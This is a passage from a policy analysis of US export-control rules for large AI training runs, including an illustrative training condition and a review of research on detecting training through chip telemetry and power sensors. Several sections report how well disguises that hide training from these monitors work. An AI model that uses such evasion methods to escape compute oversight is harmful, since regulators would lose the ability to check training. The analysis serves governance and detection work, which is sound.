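The rule did not require permission for an ordinary training run. But the Secretary of Commerce could have banned or restricted accounts for people in a country where many foreigners used American cloud services for cyberattacks. Each measure could have lasted up to a year unless the Secretary extended it. A careful laboratory in that country could have lost access because of what others there did, so the rule fails the permission test.

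Some of the drafting would be useful in a neutral rule. The duty to report could arise after training had started, if changes to the method or new evidence about the model's abilities brought the model within the definition. In another of the Commerce Department's examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer, using equipment the company owns in a building it does not. The company, not the building's owner, has to report. This settles who has the duty, which the Data Center VEU left open.

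#### Results

| Rule | Wording | Coverage | Permission | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Passes, apart from the representative | Passes for models offered in the EU | No permit, some discretion over exceptions | Mainly passes |
| SB 53 | Passes | Depends on links to California | No permit | Mainly passes |
| BIS developer proposal | Fails | Fails | No permit | Mixed |
| Commerce cloud proposal | Fails | Fails | Country-wide restrictions possible | Fails |

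Under the two American proposals together, the government would have learned of most large training runs on American cloud services. US developers would have reported their own runs, and cloud companies would have reported those of foreign customers. But the requirements would have differed by nationality. US developers would have answered questions about red-teaming, while cloud companies would have reported foreign customers' payment details and internet addresses, on a much shorter deadline.

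### The weapons bans in part 744

The 2024 Federal Register text for the Data Center VEU already contained an activity condition, the ban on part 744 activities. If the American software company in the example had started designing a biological weapon on Sahra's chips, the ban would have applied regardless of the company's nationality.

Part 744 contains quite different controls. The ban on chemical and biological weapons work applies to every country. The nuclear controls exempt a list of countries from some restrictions, and the missile controls depend partly on whether the work is in or for a D:4 country. The controls on military users apply only to certain countries, and the Entity List applies to named parties. A clause that incorporates all of part 744 therefore combines a neutral activity condition with several customer conditions.

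The November 2026 rule made this mixture more awkward by putting the remote-access control in part 744, as section 744.24. If BIS restored the 2024 text of the Data Center VEU, the old clause, read literally, would now commit approved operators not to supply restricted companies with computing power above the new threshold, while an ordinary operator could apply for a licence to do so. BIS may not have intended that result, but it shows how a ban on activities can become a ban on customers without any change to its wording.

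The weapons bans also depend on purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose during training. BIS partly addressed this in May 2025 when, according to Jenner & Block, it warned that chips for AI training may need a licence if the exporter knows the model has the potential to enable military-intelligence or weapons uses in arms-embargoed countries. A model's potential is closer than its purpose to what a training rule would have to examine. But the warning still concerns particular countries, so it would not help with a dangerous model in a country the United States trusts.

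Paragraph 9 of BIS's 2025 guidelines (*Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*) contained a broader precedent. It made operators responsible for ensuring that nobody used the chips to support human rights abuses, including censorship, unlawful surveillance and abusive genetic collection. That part of the paragraph did not mention the customer's nationality, but it was vague and BIS never enforced it.

These clauses are good evidence that an export authorization can restrict what any customer does, but weaker evidence that it can impose a training rule. The clauses require operators to prevent harmful uses, whereas a training rule would require developers to take precautions before work that may turn out to be harmless.

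### An illustrative condition

The following wording is an illustration, and no government has proposed it:

> An approved operator may not host a training run that takes a model's total training past 10^26 operations unless the developer has given BIS 30 days' notice, completed a written assessment of the severe harms the model could cause, and secured the weights to a published standard. The developer must repeat these steps each time later training adds a total of 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The same terms apply to every developer and every site.

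The threshold is the same as in SB 53 and the BIS developer proposal. It applies to a model's total training, because a limit on single runs would let a developer split training into 6 × 10^25 operations in March and another 6 × 10^25 in June. The provision on later training prevents the repeated fine-tuning that paragraph 7 seemed to allow, but still lets a hospital adapt a large model using a tiny fraction of the threshold. BIS would also have to define an operation. Its 2024 proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which matches the formula 6 × N × D.

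"Host" covers both the operator's own training and its customers'. The operator has the legal duty because BIS has no agreement with the customer, but only the developer can assess the model. Sahra would therefore have to write these terms into its contracts and refuse to start a run until the developer had met them.

The draft passes the wording test. It also does reasonably well on permission, because a developer can start after 30 days if its documents are complete. But a careless assessment counts as complete. If BIS could reject weak assessments, the rule would do more for safety, but officials would have more room to treat applicants differently. BIS could limit that discretion by publishing its criteria, deciding by a fixed date and giving reasons a developer could challenge.

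The draft's main weakness is that it covers only approved operators. Whether a company needs approval depends on where its chips are and, since November 2026, sometimes on where it is headquartered. BIS would also need to put the same text in the regulation or in every approval letter, instead of setting terms site by site as the 2024 programme allowed.

### Which existing duties would help

Many of the programme's duties would be useful for this condition, though few were written for it. The table combines duties from the 2024 and 2025 texts:

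| Duty | Fit | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs and five years of records (2025) | Unchanged | None |
| Checks for tampering and for threats from insiders (2025) | Unchanged | None |
| Dedicated storage for weights and limits on how fast data can leave (2025) | Unchanged | None to the technical standard |
| Access for US inspectors (2024) | Unchanged | None |
| Plan showing computing power for each end use (2024) | Revise | List each large run, its size and its start date |
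| Half-yearly reports on customers and use (2024) | Revise | Add notice before a large run |
| Limits on where weights may be kept (2025) | Revise | Judge the site's security, not its country or owner |
| Staff vetting and ownership review (2025) | Revise | Apply the same questions to ties with any government |
| Revocation of the authorization (2024 and 2025) | Revise | Add a power to pause a run |
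| Risk assessment and model evaluation | Missing | Create a duty for the developer |
| Reports of dangerous model behaviour | Missing | Set out what to report and how quickly |
| Competent reviewer | Missing | Name a body and publish its criteria |
| Runs split between operators | Missing | Make the developer report the total |

The weight-security duties come closest to what the condition needs. Because classification 4E091 is gone, BIS would have to apply them to models above the new threshold. Compliance might also be easier in some countries than in others, because BIS required an outside assessor recognized by the US government's cloud-security programme. An American cloud company may already employ one, while Sahra might have to bring one to Abu Dhabi.

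Staff vetting is harder to make neutral. The 2025 ban on unescorted access for former officials of restricted countries did not cover people who had worked for other countries' intelligence services. A French laboratory might worry just as much about former American intelligence officers. BIS could ask about ties to any government and judge the risk case by case, though it would probably still consider some governments more dangerous. Those judgments could be compatible with a safety purpose if BIS based them on evidence about theft, but a blanket exclusion by country is harder to defend in a neutral rule.

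Some other duties, such as the 2025 limits on where a company could place its chips, would serve no purpose in a training rule. The 2025 guidelines also made foreign operators follow American restrictions on outbound investment as if they were US persons. An Emirati operator's investments in a Chinese chip company may concern the US government, but they have little to do with whether a French customer has assessed its model. BIS could leave these duties out of a training rule without making training less safe.

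The most important gap is model evaluation. The 2024 and 2025 duties concern chips, buildings, staff, customers and weights, but none requires anyone to test what a model can do. An assessment before training can only be a forecast, because the model does not exist yet. A better rule would add tests during training and before release. Like the questions in the BIS developer proposal, these tests would cover whether the model could help someone without expertise make a biological weapon or find and exploit software flaws, and whether it can copy itself.

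Reviewing a training plan also requires people who understand the answers and can tell a serious evaluation from a superficial one. The departments that vet approved operators have expertise in export compliance, foreign policy, defence and, at the Energy Department, nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department has specialists in AI testing at NIST, but the VEU procedures don't give them a role.

### The draft applied to four developers

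Suppose an American laboratory wants to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on all 20,000 of Sahra's chips, which would take about 290 days at 40% of peak speed. It gives notice, completes the assessment and secures the weights. If it already complies with SB 53, it has probably done some of this work. But the laboratory could avoid the condition by moving the run to a Texas data center whose owner is not an approved operator. BIS could extend the condition to an approved operator's whole corporate group, as it did in 2025, but that still wouldn't cover owners with no authorization.

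An Emirati laboratory renting the same chips would have the same duties and would no longer need the discretionary permission that paragraph 7 required. This would make treatment more equal, but the laboratory might still object that it must describe its model's weaknesses to a foreign government, while the American laboratory reports to its own. It may also find it harder to train elsewhere. Strict confidentiality and an assessment format that several governments accept would reduce but not remove these differences.

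The draft would let a restricted company, such as the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group, train on the same terms as everyone else, but under the remote-access rule it could rent only 750 of Sahra's chips without a licence. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, those chips would take more than ten years to reach the draft's threshold of 10^26 operations. In practice, a restricted company could reach the threshold only if it already had a BIS licence or was training a recommender system under the exemption. A Chinese retailer with a large enough recommender would have to give the same notice as an American one.

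The fourth developer plans to publish its weights. Securing them during training still makes sense, since a thief could otherwise get the model before the developer has finished testing it. The duty to secure them should end after publication. The risk assessment matters more for this developer than for the others, because the developer cannot withdraw the model if someone discovers a dangerous ability later.

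If BIS copied the 2025 exemption for intentional publication into the draft, it should make clear that developers who plan to publish must still take precautions beforehand. The EU takes a similar approach, exempting open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A complete exemption for open weights would be neutrally worded but would help countries whose developers often publish their models, including China.

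### Can a neutral rule sit beside a customer ban?

On one view, a training rule can be nationality-neutral even if a separate ban limits who may rent a large amount of computing power, because the training rule only sets the precautions for everyone who may. On this view, the training rule is neutral as long as its own trigger, duties and exemptions are the same for everyone, and a restricted company that gets a licence has no extra training duties.

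The other answer is that the training rule is not neutral, because developers face it together with the chip access rule. A restricted company could write an excellent risk assessment and still be turned away, while a less careful American laboratory could start training after 30 days. The combined system fails the coverage test, and it gives restricted companies no reason to cooperate with a safety review they will probably never reach.

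The two rules could also interfere with each other. BIS would learn from a training notice who the developer is, who owns it and what it is building, which is the information BIS needs to enforce the ban. A Singapore laboratory with a large Chinese shareholder might therefore describe its ownership carefully and its model vaguely, or divide the run to stay below the threshold. If operators also kept restricted companies on separate machines, as Morrison Foerster suggests, it could become harder to see all of a developer's training in one place.

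The first answer is right about the text of the training rule, and the second about the system as a whole. Which one matters depends on the rule's purpose. If the United States wants common precautions at approved sites, a rule that is neutral among permitted customers would be a large improvement on paragraph 7. If it wants a standard that China might also accept, the ban would be a serious obstacle, since Chinese officials would have little reason to consider a system that excludes their companies neutral.

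BIS could keep the rules further apart by publishing them separately and sending training notices to a safety reviewer instead of its enforcement staff. It could also prohibit using those notices to investigate a customer's nationality unless there was evidence of fraud. But an agency responsible for stopping diversion would find it hard to ignore a notice showing that a restricted company was behind a training run.

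## What a data center operator can know about a training run

To apply the illustrative condition to the French developer, Sahra needs to know whether a job is training, how large it is and how much training the model has already had. Sahra's records give a fairly good upper bound on the job's size and some evidence of whether it is training, but almost no information about training done elsewhere.

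### Operators as intermediaries

Early proposals for checking training runs started with the chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggested that firmware on each chip should occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. Developers would keep records showing how their training had produced those weights, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build a hidden stock. An inspector could compare the snapshots with the records while the models and data stayed confidential. The plan depended on new firmware and a form of mathematical proof that researchers had not finished developing.

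Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a scheme that governments could start sooner, in which companies that rent out computing power would check and report high-risk customers, much as banks do, above a threshold that the government could adjust. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, then argued that these companies could in practice protect models from theft, keep records, check what customers were doing and cut off those who broke the rules. Because a few large operators serve many developers, a government would have fewer companies to deal with.

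A data center operator knows how many machines a customer has but must estimate what those machines computed, whereas a bank knows the exact amount of every payment.

### What an operator sees in ordinary business

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial operators between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of several. Their findings come to roughly this:

| Information | Does the operator normally have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
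|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but the job probably runs less efficiently |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some operators collect it | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Code, training data and model design | No | Depends on the method of checking |

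None of this shows what a model is for or what it will be able to do. Training a model to translate contracts and training one to design proteins could produce very similar records if the models were the same size and trained on the same machines. Sahra would learn the purpose only from the developer.

How much an operator sees also depends on what it sells. In a managed service, the operator runs the software and the customer uploads data or sends requests. Because the operator's systems start each job, the operator knows whether the job is training and often which model is involved, even if its contract forbids employees from opening the data.

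Developers of large models more often rent whole machines. The operator may keep a layer of its own software on each machine, which lets it measure how hard the chips are working. If it rents out the machines as "bare metal", the customer controls all the software on them. The operator still controls the network and can measure how much power the machines use, but Heim and colleagues say that readings from inside the machines become difficult to collect.

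A third kind of company only houses the customer's own chips. It supplies the building, electricity, cooling and an internet connection, and may not know how many chips are inside. It could estimate the number from electricity use, since 32,500 H100s need around 45 megawatts at about 1.4 kilowatts each. But under the 2025 terms, the owner of the chips had to hold the authorization, so the developer would have been reporting on itself.

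The same difficulty arises when a developer trains in its own data center or an operator has invested in its customer. The operator may know everything about the run and have good reason to keep quiet. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protections in these cases, since the government can't rely on an independent company to check the developer's account.

### From chip-hours to operations

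An operator can estimate a training run's total operations by multiplying the number of chips and the hours they ran, both from its billing records, by the chips' peak speed, from published specifications, and their utilization, the share of that speed they achieve. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists 16 H100s at 15,840 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 990 trillion per chip.

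The capacity threshold in the November 2026 rule equals about 758 H100s. At 40% utilization, they perform

758 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second

and need about 333 million seconds, or 10.6 years, to reach 10^26 operations. To finish in 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds, a developer would need

10^26 ÷ (7.776 × 10^6 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.40) ≈ 32,500 chips

or 43 times as many.

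Utilization is the weakest input, because 40% is an assumption and the real figure varies from run to run. Heim and colleagues assumed 34% and estimated that a run of this size would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. Their number looks too high. At 34% and the speed above, the answer is about 38,000, and 60,000 would imply a peak speed of only 630 trillion operations per second. The length of the numbers matters even more, since an H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones:

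| Assumption | Time for 758 H100s to reach 10^26 | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% utilization | 10.6 years | 32,500 |
| 16-bit, 34% utilization | 12.4 years | 38,200 |
| 8-bit, 40% utilization | 5.3 years | 16,200 |

TPP does not reflect this last difference because it adjusts for bit length, which gives the H100 almost the same figure at 8 bits as at 16.

The uncertainty matters less for small customers. Even at full speed on 8-bit numbers, 10^26 operations take 14 million H100-hours. A customer that has used fewer cannot have completed such a run on those machines, whatever software it ran. Sahra could therefore skip the hospital group and question only the few customers that have used enough H100-hours.

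#### Capacity and training thresholds

Sahra can apply a capacity threshold on the day a customer signs, because the contract states the number of chips. But the November threshold is far too low to stand in for a training threshold of 10^26 operations, because 758 H100s would be obsolete long before they finished such a run.

It can also miss a fairly large run. The 700 H100s that a restricted company could rent for two years without a licence could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in that time, which is above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company that used 32,500 H100s only to answer chatbot questions would never cross a training threshold.

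Capacity is more useful for deciding when to ask a customer about its plans. Suppose the French developer leases 12,000 of Sahra's chips for 180 days, and each chip has a peak speed of 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, slightly above the H100's. At 40% utilization, the chips would perform about 7.5 × 10^25 operations in total, but above about 54% they would pass 10^26. Sahra can't know in advance whether they will pass that level, but it knows the lease is large enough to make a reportable run possible. Before handing over the machines, it could require the developer to state its plans.

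The estimate also counts everything the chips do. The developer might divide its 12,000 chips among forty experiments, or use half of them to serve customers. The operator's total is therefore an upper limit on the size of any single run, and finding the actual size requires knowing which chips were training the same model.

### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use the same chips in different ways. During inference, data passes through the model once to produce an answer. In training, the chips also calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as that pass, and then update the weights. When many chips train one model, they usually stop to exchange results after each step, so their power use rises and falls about once a second.

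In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that operators could probably recognize large pre-training and inference jobs from such patterns. The best evidence at the time came from classifiers that distinguished types of AI job with about 95% accuracy. But researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves under controlled conditions, and Heim and colleagues warned that a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer. Experiments in 2026 also tested the harder case in which someone tries to hide the training.

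#### Readings from inside the chip

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the most relevant test for an operator that rents out machines. The test collected nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, the classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and it wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training. If that rate held for whole jobs, an operator with 1,000 non-training jobs would have to investigate about 30 of them unnecessarily.

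Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. The classifier worked well against most disguises, including ones it had not seen before. It did worst, catching 43% to 87% of cases, when the person hiding the training could study how an earlier version worked. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. This result is encouraging for a rule on large runs, but the biggest test used eight chips, and a run of 10^26 operations needs thousands.

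These results assume that the readings are genuine. Sahra can usually trust them when it controls the machine and its customer doesn't. BIS could not trust them if it suspected Sahra, because Sahra could send false readings. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that in that case chips would need tamper-resistant hardware to protect the readings, which is a much bigger project than training a classifier.

#### Sensors outside the chip

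An inspector could avoid relying on the operator's readings by bringing a sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during weight updates.

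Four methods meant to make training look like inference slowed it by 28% to 69%. Each disguise was tested against a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the hardest one 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and adding a rule to detect the dip raised that to at least 98%. All the tests used a single chip and models of 4 to 21 billion parameters.

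Another method checks whether the chips' power use matches the work the operator has declared. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested recording the power pattern of approved work and later checking that the chips still matched it. They were sceptical of simpler measurements because a developer might make training look like inference by slowing it by, say, 20%. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector learned only idle and inference patterns and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

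The weak point is the original recording. If it leaves out some legitimate work, the detector may raise constant false alarms, which the inspector will notice. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson found that replaying a known training job to test the alarm exposes some of these failures but not all.

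#### Meters for a whole building

A sensor on every chip would be impractical in a data center of Sahra's size, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied what a single power meter for the building could show. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated a data center's power use. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter had to take at least two readings a second.

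The strongest disguise in the study hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with the disguise took 93% more computation. Few developers would readily pay for that much extra computation on a run of 10^26 operations.

A more basic limitation is that the meter cannot show whether a training run exceeds a size threshold. It detects a regular rhythm, which any permitted training or fine-tuning in the building also produces. If Sahra's hospital group is legitimately training a small imaging model, the meter cannot show whether the signal comes from that job or from one above the threshold. It can also miss training without synchronized steps and mistake other cyclical work for training.

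Power draw is even less reliable for measuring the quantity of computation. The same amount of electricity can power very different amounts of work, because the energy needed for an operation varies with the numbers involved, their format and the chip's settings. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers used measurements from Nvidia A100s to calculate how much hidden computation a power meter would fail to rule out. In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 116% of the machines' capacity for declared work, exceeding 100% because hidden work could use a faster number format. One schedule they constructed hid at least 41%.

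If that 41% held for 32,500 H100s over 90 days, it would amount to about 10^26 operations, enough for a reportable training run. Letting the inspector repeat the declared work under observed conditions, along with other restrictions, reduced the figure to 5.9%, or about 1.5 × 10^25 operations on the same cluster. Counting chips and hours is cruder but gives a more reliable upper limit.

None of these experiments tried to distinguish training a recommender system from training a language model, a distinction operators need for the exemption in the November rule. A classifier that recognizes training does not thereby identify which type of model is being trained.

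### Split runs, reinforcement learning and confidential computing

The experiments mostly concern a job that starts and finishes on machines someone can watch. Developers don't always work that way.

#### Runs spread over several operators

If a developer divides a run among several operators, each sees only its own part. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that dividing a run this way would be difficult for the models that matter most. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much computation as the last, so if the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to find more than ten suitable operators to keep each part below it. This argument is strong for a run of 10^27 operations but weak for one of 1.2 × 10^26, which two operators could host between them.

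Methods for training across distant sites have also improved. Rahman modelled runs spread over many sites, each too small to fall under proposed registration rules, and concluded that such runs could exceed every existing training threshold, though their cost rises steeply with size. The conclusion for 10^26 operations is a long extrapolation, because the largest published run of this kind used about 5 × 10^23. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that the trend matters because a training threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay safe.

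Operators could compare records to find training runs split among them, though sharing customer data with competitors raises antitrust problems. Rahman expects chip registries and whistleblowers to be more useful than monitoring internet traffic, since training across sites can use less bandwidth than many home internet connections provide.

A partly trained model causes a similar problem without any attempt at evasion. Suppose the French developer trains a model in France with 8 × 10^25 operations and moves it to Abu Dhabi for another 3 × 10^25. The illustrative condition applies because it counts the model's total training. But Sahra sees only a large upload, which could be training data, and a job well below the threshold, so it has to rely on what the developer says about the earlier training.

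#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which the model generates many answers, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Generating the answers is inference, while adjusting the weights is training, and a developer may do both on the same machines or separate ones.

This complicates the count as well as the classification. By the usual formula, a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on one. If a developer generates ten answers for every one it trains on, generation takes 20N operations for each 6N of training. A job that uses 1.3 × 10^26 operations would then use 10^26 to generate answers and only 3 × 10^25 to change the model. The job crosses a 10^26 threshold only if generation counts. BIS's 2025 definition excluded collecting and preparing data, which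 a developer could have cited to leave generation out, although the separate counting rule for model-generated data supported including it. A new rule would need to specify whether generation counts.

An operator would also find such a job harder to recognize. The 2024 judgement that classification was feasible covered only pre-training and inference. In the nearest later evidence, Rahman and Tajdari mixed weight updates with inference as a disguise. Their existing classifier caught only about half of these runs, but it caught 87% to 100% after they trained it on other disguises. The jobs were small and designed to deceive, so the results are only a rough guide to how an honest laboratory's reinforcement learning would look.

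#### Confidential computing

Some newer processors, including the H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that hides a customer's code and data from whoever owns the machine. If the French developer uses this environment, Sahra cannot inspect the job's code or data, even if a contract or a court allows it to. Sahra can still count the chips and hours the job uses and measure its power use and network traffic.

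The same hardware could give a regulator better evidence, because it can produce a signed statement about what ran inside the protected area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to take measurements and sign them so that a recipient can tell they are genuine. In principle, a developer could prove how many operations a run used without revealing its data. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that nobody had yet fully validated these methods in commercial use. A signed total would also cover only the machines that produced it, so it wouldn't reveal earlier training elsewhere.

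### Confidentiality and the proposed remedies

Developers have reasons to protect their code and data, but the basic records are sensitive too. A competitor that knew how many chips a developer had reserved, and for how long, could guess when the developer's next model would appear and roughly how large it would be. Some operators build their own AI models, which makes them competitors.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) counts confidentiality as an advantage of rules based on computation, because an operator can check the amount used without seeing the model's design or training data. This is largely true of chip-hours but less clearly true of detailed power recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals of this kind to recover the design and even the weights of models. An inspector may not need so much detail, since Gargiulo and Kulp's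 classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the number of samples per second by a factor of 256.

**Developer declarations** are the least burdensome remedy. In the process that Heim and colleagues outline, the operator identifies which of its machines could support a very large run, verifies who wants to use them, asks what the customer intends to do, and compares the answer with its records. A declaration would arrive before the run, unlike the half-yearly reports of 2024. The French developer might declare that it will use 12,000 of Sahra's chips for one 180-day run, that it expects a total of 7.5 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilization, and that the model has had no earlier training. Sahra could check the number of chips and days and estimate the total operations, but it could not check the claim about earlier training. The rule would therefore need to penalize the developer as well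 as Sahra for false statements.

Third-party auditors could learn more than the operator, because a developer might show an auditor under contract what it would never show its operator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) lists repeating part of a declared job as a verification method, alongside network monitoring and whistleblower programmes. An auditor who reruns a sample of the training and gets matching results has good evidence that the developer's records are real. However, the developer must trust another organization with its secrets, and the auditor needs the skill to understand the code and enough computing power to rerun the sample. For a nationality-neutral rule, BIS would also have to accept auditors based on their competence and independence, since an Emirati laboratory may object to an American auditor as much as to an American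 inspector.

**Limited disclosure** leaves most of the information with the operator. Heim and colleagues suggest that operators could report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They also suggest that the United States could let operators report to a customer's own government if the customer is from a close ally. That might avoid a conflict with European privacy law, but it would give a French developer a choice of regulator that an Emirati developer lacked, and a neutral rule has to avoid such differences.

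Even if a company promises to keep records private, a government can compel it to hand them over. Heim and colleagues point to China's 2017 intelligence law and to American surveillance orders covering more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. A foreign developer might therefore prefer that Sahra keep only chip-hours and a signed total, rather than store detailed logs for five years as the 2025 terms required. With only those records, an inspector who later suspected a false declaration would have much less to check it against.

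## Whether export law and chip supply could support a general training rule

Evidence about a training run is useful to BIS only if it has the legal power to act on it and some hold over the company that runs the chips. Using chip authorizations to carry a general training rule depends on five premises:

1. US law permits such a condition.
2. Operators want American chips enough to accept it.
3. Host governments consent.
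4. BIS can enforce it.
5. It reaches the developers whose training is dangerous.

The argument needs all five, and reach is by far the weakest. The law leaves more room than it may seem to, at least for a narrow version of the rule.

### What the Export Control Reform Act allows

BIS created the Data Center VEU under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US statute on exports of dual-use goods. According to BIS's Federal Register notice, the Act authorizes the agency to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers, to require licences "or other authorizations", and to take any other lawful action needed to carry out the Act. That language easily covers a condition in an approval letter. BIS has attached conditions to licences for decades, and many of the chips are intended for training.

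The limits come from the Act's purposes. Congress declared that the government should use export controls only as far as necessary to protect national security, significantly advance foreign policy or meet international obligations. BIS used similar terms in 2024, when it wrote that it would tailor each operator's conditions to "the national security and foreign policy risks presented".

Some AI safety duties meet that standard easily. In the same notice, BIS warned that advanced models could make it easier to develop cyberweapons and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A duty to assess a planned model for this risk, or to protect its weights from theft, follows directly from that concern, whoever the developer is. The danger of a model acting against its developer's wishes is less familiar to export law, but a model that broke into American computer systems from Abu Dhabi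 would plainly be a security problem. Duties to test for discrimination, bad medical advice or harm to teenagers would be much harder to justify. BIS would therefore have to narrow the "severe harms" in the illustrative condition to those with a clear security link.

The Act also makes any such rule more likely to depend on nationality. Suppose BIS claims that an unassessed training run in Abu Dhabi threatens national security but imposes no duty on the same run in Texas. BIS could say that it has no power over the Texas run, which is mostly true. But if someone challenged the rule, the easiest defence would be that foreign sites and developers are riskier. A rule defended that way will tend to acquire exemptions for trusted countries, as paragraph 7 did in 2025.

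BIS can't avoid the problem by regulating the training directly. Apart from exporting goods, the Act lets the government control what Americans do only when it relates to a short list of subjects, such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military or intelligence services. Ordinary AI training isn't on that list, so BIS has to impose any general training rule through its controls on chips.

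A court might never decide how far this power goes. Congress exempted export controls from the ordinary statute on judicial review, so challengers have narrower grounds, such as a claim that BIS plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. An operator that volunteered for the programme would have little reason to sue over a notice requirement. A worldwide rule would attract more challengers, who could cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political significance.

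#### The case for a separate statute

Critics of the export route can accept that a narrow condition would be lawful and still think export law is the wrong tool. Congress wrote the 2018 Act to control which goods leave the country and who gets them. Congress did not debate how safe an AI model must be, who is qualified to judge that, or what a developer can do if the government judges wrongly. A safety statute could settle those questions and also cover training inside the United States.

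This argument is persuasive against a permit system, in which officials would decide which models may exist. It is weaker against notice and security duties, which burden developers less and resemble what BIS already requires of operators. The law therefore supports a modest condition on cyber and weapons risks, but not a general AI safety code administered by BIS.

### How much operators need the chips

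For a notice rule, the price of accepting the condition is low. If Sahra's 20,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, an unplanned delay of 30 days costs

20,000 × 24 × 30 × $2 = $28.8 million

but a developer that plans ahead can give notice while it is still preparing its data and lose nothing. Few operators would give up the newest American chips over that. A permit with no deadline would be different, because the operator could not tell customers when their runs would start.

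Operators can get chips without a Data Center VEU, though. The large Gulf projects used individual licences. If only the VEU carried a training condition, companies would have a reason to prefer individual licences, so BIS would have to put the same condition in both.

#### Chips from other suppliers

The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to many foreign-made chips, so buying from a company outside the United States does not by itself avoid that law. In practice, the alternative is a Chinese supplier, above all Huawei. BIS claims some authority over Huawei's chips too. In May 2025 it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology without permission. But a data center that buys only from Huawei has much less to lose from ignoring BIS.

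Supply was the main constraint on that option in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June of that year that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and that most or all would go to customers in China. Private estimates were higher. The Ascend 910C performs roughly 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilization a developer that wanted to finish a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would need

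10^26 ÷ (7.776 × 10^6 × 780 × 10^12 × 0.40) ≈ 41,000 chips

or about a fifth of the annual output in Kessler's estimate. The real number would probably be larger, since Huawei's software is less mature and developers may not reach 40%.

Chinese chips could thus support a few very large runs in 2025, but hardly a large export business. Kessler's figure is now about eighteen months old, and Huawei has had strong reasons to expand since then. The trend matters more than the exact number, because each increase in exportable Chinese supply reduces what BIS can demand in return for American chips. The operators most likely to switch to Chinese chips are those whose customers most want to avoid scrutiny.

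#### What happened to Samsung and SK hynix

An operator also has to consider how long its authorization will last. The best evidence comes from Samsung and SK hynix, which both make memory chips in China. In October 2023 BIS widened their validated end-user status so that they could bring in American equipment without individual licences. The South Korean government described the arrangement as indefinite, but less than two years later BIS announced that it would stop at the end of 2025.

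BIS called the status a loophole that gave a few foreign companies a privilege no American-owned chip factory had, but it did not accuse either company of breaking the conditions. It said it would license what the companies needed to run their existing Chinese plants, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. It expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year as a result. Reuters reported at the end of December 2025 that the government had instead given both companies annual licences covering equipment for 2026.

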